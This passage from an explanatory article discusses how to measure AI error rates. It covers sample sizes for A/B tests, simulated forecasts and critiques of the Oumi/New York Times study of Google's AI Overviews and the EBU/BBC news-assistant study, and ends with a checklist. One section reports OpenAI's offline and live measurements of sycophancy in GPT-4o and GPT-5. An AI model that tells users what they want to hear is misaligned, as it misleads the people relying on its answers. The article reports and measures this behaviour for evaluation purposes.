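The developer should assign each user, rather than each message, to a model so that nobody switches models mid-conversation. The two groups ask different questions, so their answers form two separate samples, and detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4% takes at least 6,700 graded answers per group.

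GPT-5's launch offers a rare chance to compare offline and live results, though the results are for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than factual errors. In the offline test, OpenAI scored models' responses to a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. It also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests.

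| Change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline score | From 0.145 to 0.052, a fall of 64% |
| Live prevalence, free users | A fall of 69% |
| Live prevalence, paid users | A fall of 75% |

The offline test correctly predicted the direction of the change and came close on its size. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and gives no margins of error. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy using scores on production-like conversations, so a large improvement on both measures was likely. Readers can't tell how often either model was sycophantic in use, because OpenAI didn't publish the live rates, and the offline score is a poor guide to them since OpenAI picked messages that could cause trouble.

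Once everyone has the new model, the developer can keep grading a small random sample of answers. Small samples detect only large changes quickly. With 500 answers a week and a true error rate of 5%, the weekly figure will vary between about 3% and 7% by chance alone. Detecting a rise to 6% with 80% probability takes about 3,900 answers, or eight weeks. The evaluator should also have the grader occasionally reassess old answers using the evidence saved with them, because a change in those verdicts would mean that the grader has changed, not the product.

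### Scoring a forecast of factual errors

Suppose a developer applied deployment simulation to factual errors and got these invented results, ignoring sampling error:

| Measurement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Old model in production | 6.0% |
| Old model, simulated on its own users' queries | 7.5% |
| New model, simulated on the old model's queries | 5.0% |
| New model in production | 4.8% |
| New model, simulated on its own users' queries | 6.0% |

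The uncorrected forecast of 5.0% was close to the real error rate of 4.8% only because two errors nearly cancelled. The test environment exaggerated both models' error rates by a quarter, but the new model's users asked harder questions, which raised its simulated error rate from 5.0% to 6.0%. Correcting for the environment before release would have given a forecast of 4.0%, which is further from the real rate because it leaves out the effect of the harder questions.

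The last row therefore justifies another simulation after release. Without it, the developer would probably trust the uncorrected method and could be badly wrong at the next launch, when the two errors might add up instead. Sampling error can also hide the difference between the two forecasts. Distinguishing 4.0% from 4.8% reliably takes about 10,000 graded answers in each sample.

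## Two public studies examined: Google's AI Overviews and news assistants

Outsiders can't run checks of that kind. They can only ask a product their own questions and grade the answers. Two such studies received wide press coverage.

The first study covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. In April 2026, the New York Times reported that the overviews were right about nine times out of ten, and that Google was therefore giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The second study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU/BBC, 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. It found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news.

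| | AI Overviews study | News study |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | SimpleQA's 4,326 questions | 30 questions taken from audience searches |
| System | Google Search, through an automated browser | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity |
| Period | October 2025 and February 2026 | 24 May to 10 June 2025 |
| Unit | One overview, or one claim | One response |
| Grader | Two AI models | 271 journalists |
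| Margin of error | None given | None given |
| What the headline describes | All Google searches | AI assistants' answers about news in general |

### What Oumi measured

Oumi, the startup that did the analysis for the Times, sells tools for building AI models. Its software entered each SimpleQA question into Google and took a screenshot of the overview. If no overview appeared, it retried several times, a minute apart. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer key. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Oumi also found an improvement among the questions that had usable overviews both times, so a change in questions can't explain the improvement.

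The 91% covers only the overviews that Oumi could assess, which were those where every citation pointed to a particular passage on a web page and Oumi's software found that passage. Neither Oumi nor the Times gives the number of overviews that passed. The Times mentions 5,380 cited sources, and the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 88% of overviews cited at least three. If the 5,380 counts every citation, it would correspond to fewer than 2,000 overviews, though there could be more if it counts distinct pages. Even with 1,900 overviews, the margin of error would be only about 1.3 points, so the selection of overviews is a bigger worry than the sample size.

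Retrying also affects which overviews are in the sample. Suppose two queries are searched equally often, and Google shows an overview on 90% of searches for the first and 20% for the second. In ordinary use, the first produces 4.5 times as many overviews as the second. With up to five independent tries, Oumi would get an overview for the first almost every time and for the second 67% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.5. Google says that it shows overviews where it has high confidence in their quality. If the overviews that appear only occasionally are less reliable, retrying made Google's measured error rate higher than the rate in ordinary use.

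Oumi checked its graders by hand on a small scale. A person reviewed 25 accurate overviews and found that HallOumi, Oumi's model for checking claims against sources, produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The 3% presumably refers to claims, since one overview in 25 would be 4%. Oumi gives no such figures for the model that judged correctness, which its post calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. If that model wrongly rejected 2% of correct overviews and missed no errors, the true error rate would be 7.1%, not 9%.

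A newer version of HallOumi checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in an overview. The passages supported 67% of claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi calls such overviews "trustworthy". By that definition, 61% would be untrustworthy, but the headline of Oumi's post says 50%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. GPT-5 judged only the fact that the question asked for, so a "correct" overview can contain a false claim. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date.

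A larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), found much better support for the overviews' claims. The researchers collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0%, a third of the rate Oumi found. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with one another on 1.4% and didn't mention 7.0%.

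The two studies used different evidence as well as different questions. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages Google had cited, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages and accepted vague support, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from SimpleQA. The 11.0% may also be somewhat low. People agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 verdicts, but both mistakes were among the 40 claims it had passed. If both claims were unsupported, and the same share of all passed claims was too, the true figure would be about 15%.

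### Google's objections and Oumi's replies

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA's answer key contains errors, that one AI was grading another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. Ortiz (2026) reports these objections in more detail in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

Oumi responded to criticism of the answer key by saying that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version that Google prefers. This shows that the faulty questions don't change a model's score much, but three points is a third of the overviews' 9% error rate. OpenAI itself estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, so the overviews' error rate on sound questions could be nearer 6%.

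Oumi defended its use of an AI grader by pointing to its hand checks and saying that everyone in the field, including Google, uses such graders. But common use doesn't make a grader accurate. Grading a few hundred overviews by hand, and reporting missed errors and false alarms separately, would address the objection much better than checking 25.

Oumi's reply doesn't address the third objection. Google is right that 91% is not the accuracy of AI Overviews on the searches people make. But SimpleQA Verified, the set Google prefers, is a selection from the same questions, so it is no closer to real searches than the set Oumi used.

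That doesn't tell us whether the real figure is higher or lower. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA's questions were selected to be difficult, which raises the failure rate, but that they are meant for models without web access. So we don't know how much harder these questions are for Google than ordinary searches.

SimpleQA also leaves out questions whose answers change, so it couldn't have revealed the mistake that opens the Times article. A man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google displayed an overview denying the death above a news story about it. And SimpleQA contains only full questions, whereas 64% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected came from searches that weren't worded as questions.

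Google could settle the matter by having independent graders assess a random sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google hasn't published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the objection about queries "somewhat valid" but defended testing through the normal search page because outsiders have no better option. Testing the product itself was a strength of the study, since Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search.

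### From 9% to "tens of millions" an hour

The Times's most quoted figure comes from multiplying the error rate by the number of Google searches. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview. A better formula is

$$\text{wrong overviews per hour}=S\times a\times e,$$

where $S$ is the number of searches per hour, $a$ is the share that show an overview and $e$ is the error rate of the overviews that people actually see.

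Estimates of $a$ vary greatly depending on which searches are sampled. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the browsing records of 900 American adults, chosen to be as representative as possible. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports figures from two companies that track search results, Similarweb and Semrush. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used a fixed list of queries.

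| Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|
| American panel's real searches, March 2025 | 18% |
| Trending US searches, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending searches worded as questions | 64.7% |
| Similarweb, July 2026 | about 43% |
| Semrush, July 2026 | about 48% |
| 499 English queries in the Baidu and Google audit | 97.0% |

The panel figure comes from the best sample but is out of date. Trackers reported 13% to 20% in mid-2025, close to the panel's 18%, which gives some reason to believe the trackers' newer, higher figures. The trending searches are recent, but half of them are about sport.

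| Share with an overview | Error rate | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the Times's figure implies | 9% | 51 million |
| 43% to 48% | 9% | 22 to 25 million |
| 18% | 9% | 9 million |
| 50% (invented) | 2% (invented) | 5.7 million |

The "tens of millions" estimate still holds with the trackers' figures for July 2026, but only if the overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the error rate for real searches, and nobody outside Google has the data to say whether that rate is 2%, 9% or something else.

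Other outlets published variations of the calculation. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches show an overview and calculated 225 billion wrong summaries a year. This calculation is more careful than the Times's but uses the same 9% error rate.

### How the broadcasters chose their questions

For the news study, the BBC and EBU started from real queries. They drew up a long list of top search questions from BBC audiences, added others from EBU data, and chose the 30 for which the most participating broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. They didn't consider difficulty or look for questions likely to cause errors.

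Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put these 30 questions to the four assistants. One broadcaster, Finland's Yle, asked them in two languages, so there were $30\times23\times4=2{,}760$ possible responses. Journalists graded 2,709 of these, and the 45% comes from those grades. They also graded 353 responses to local questions that some broadcasters added.

The test was probably easier than real use. Requiring wide coverage excluded local stories and any subject that few broadcasters had written about, where a search would find less. The team also had to finalize the list well before the test, so it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

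The wording of the prompts may have made the test harder. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would write. When Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was and told it to use Yle's sources, ChatGPT named Pope Francis, who had died the month before, and cited Wikipedia's page about Yle. ChatGPT could have named the wrong Pope without the instruction, but it probably wouldn't have cited that page. The journalists didn't penalise assistants for using other outlets. However, we can't tell how many of the sourcing problems the instruction caused, because there was no second run without it.

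### What the 45% counts

According to the headline of the EBU's press release, the largest study of its kind shows that AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time (EBU, 2025). The 45% includes every response with a significant issue in accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing or the separation of opinion from fact, so an entirely true answer could count because it had no links. The figure closest to a factual error rate is the 20% of responses with significant accuracy problems, including misquotation.

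The choice of measure also changes which assistant looks worst. The last column of the table below comes from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

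Gemini did by far the worst on the headline measure but the best on factual accuracy alone. With misquotation included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. The headline measure would have misled someone who wanted correct facts and didn't care about links.

The journalists graded each response without knowing which assistant had written it, and judged it by the facts on the day it appeared. Project teams then reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported. But the report describes no similar search for issues the journalists missed, and gives no figure for how often two journalists would have agreed. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since AI assistants compete with broadcasters for their audience.

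### Why 2,709 responses are worth about 540 questions

Each core question has about 90 responses. They show very well how assistants handled that question in the spring of 2025, but another 90 responses to the same question would add little about how assistants handle news in general. Each question is a cluster, like a user who sends several queries.

The report allows a rough estimate of the effect. For the six worst and six best of the 30 questions, it lists the share of responses with a significant issue other than sourcing. The shares range from 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" to 9% for a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The shares for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%. If they are evenly spread over that range, the average for all 30 questions is about 29% and the standard deviation across questions is 10.6 points. The standard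 error of the average is then $10.6/\sqrt{30}\approx1.9$ points, for a margin of about four points either way.

With 2,709 different questions, the margin would be 1.7 points. A margin of four points is what about 540 different questions would give, with one response each. (Depending on where the 18 unlisted questions fall, the number could be anywhere from about 380 to 680.)

Even this is generous, because it treats the 30 questions as a random sample of everything people ask about the news. At least four of them are about Donald Trump. The questions came from searches rather than conversations with assistants, and each counts equally, no matter how many people asked it.

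Because every broadcaster used the same 30 questions, the study could show that the problems occur in all 14 languages and with all four assistants. It is much better evidence for that than for the 45% figure.

The report also compares the BBC's own results with those of an earlier BBC test. The share of responses with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy problems could be chance, even if every response were independent. The fall in issues of any kind is too large to be chance on that assumption, but the later questions were less likely to involve fast-moving stories, so the assistants may have improved by less than 14 points.

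### Later studies of AI and news

The EBU said in October 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published another round by early December 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are long out of date. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish research organisation presented a replication with similar results in January 2026.

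*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about BBC news, using 12,600 model-question pairs. Each question had five answer options, which made grading easy but also helped the models. In a one-day check with free responses, accuracy dropped by 16–17%.

The British fact-checkers Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. That makes roughly 7,700 answers to very few questions, a sensible design for testing whether answers change from day to day, and they did. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others.

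### A checklist for published error rates

Just before the American elections of November 2026, news outlets reported two error rates for chatbots' answers to election questions. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found at least one clear factual error in 5.1%. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency behind the first figure didn't report how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers. Without those details, nobody can say why the first rate is about eight times the second.

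According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the second study found that 10.9% of all answers had a clear error or a misleading claim, and 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results.

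These questions would expose most of the problems in this section:

1. Who wrote the questions, and did anyone keep or drop them because of how models had answered?
2. Did the test use the product that people use, with the same search tools, settings and instructions, and on what date?
3. Is the rate a share of claims, of answers or of questions, and what happened to refusals and missing answers?
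4. What counts as an error? Would a true answer without a source count?
5. Who graded the answers, and how many errors and false alarms did a separate check of the grader find?
6. How many different questions were there, as opposed to answers, and does the margin of error allow for that?
7. Which users and queries does the headline describe, and did the questions come from them?
8. If someone has turned the rate into a number of errors, does every figure in the multiplication describe the same searches or conversations?
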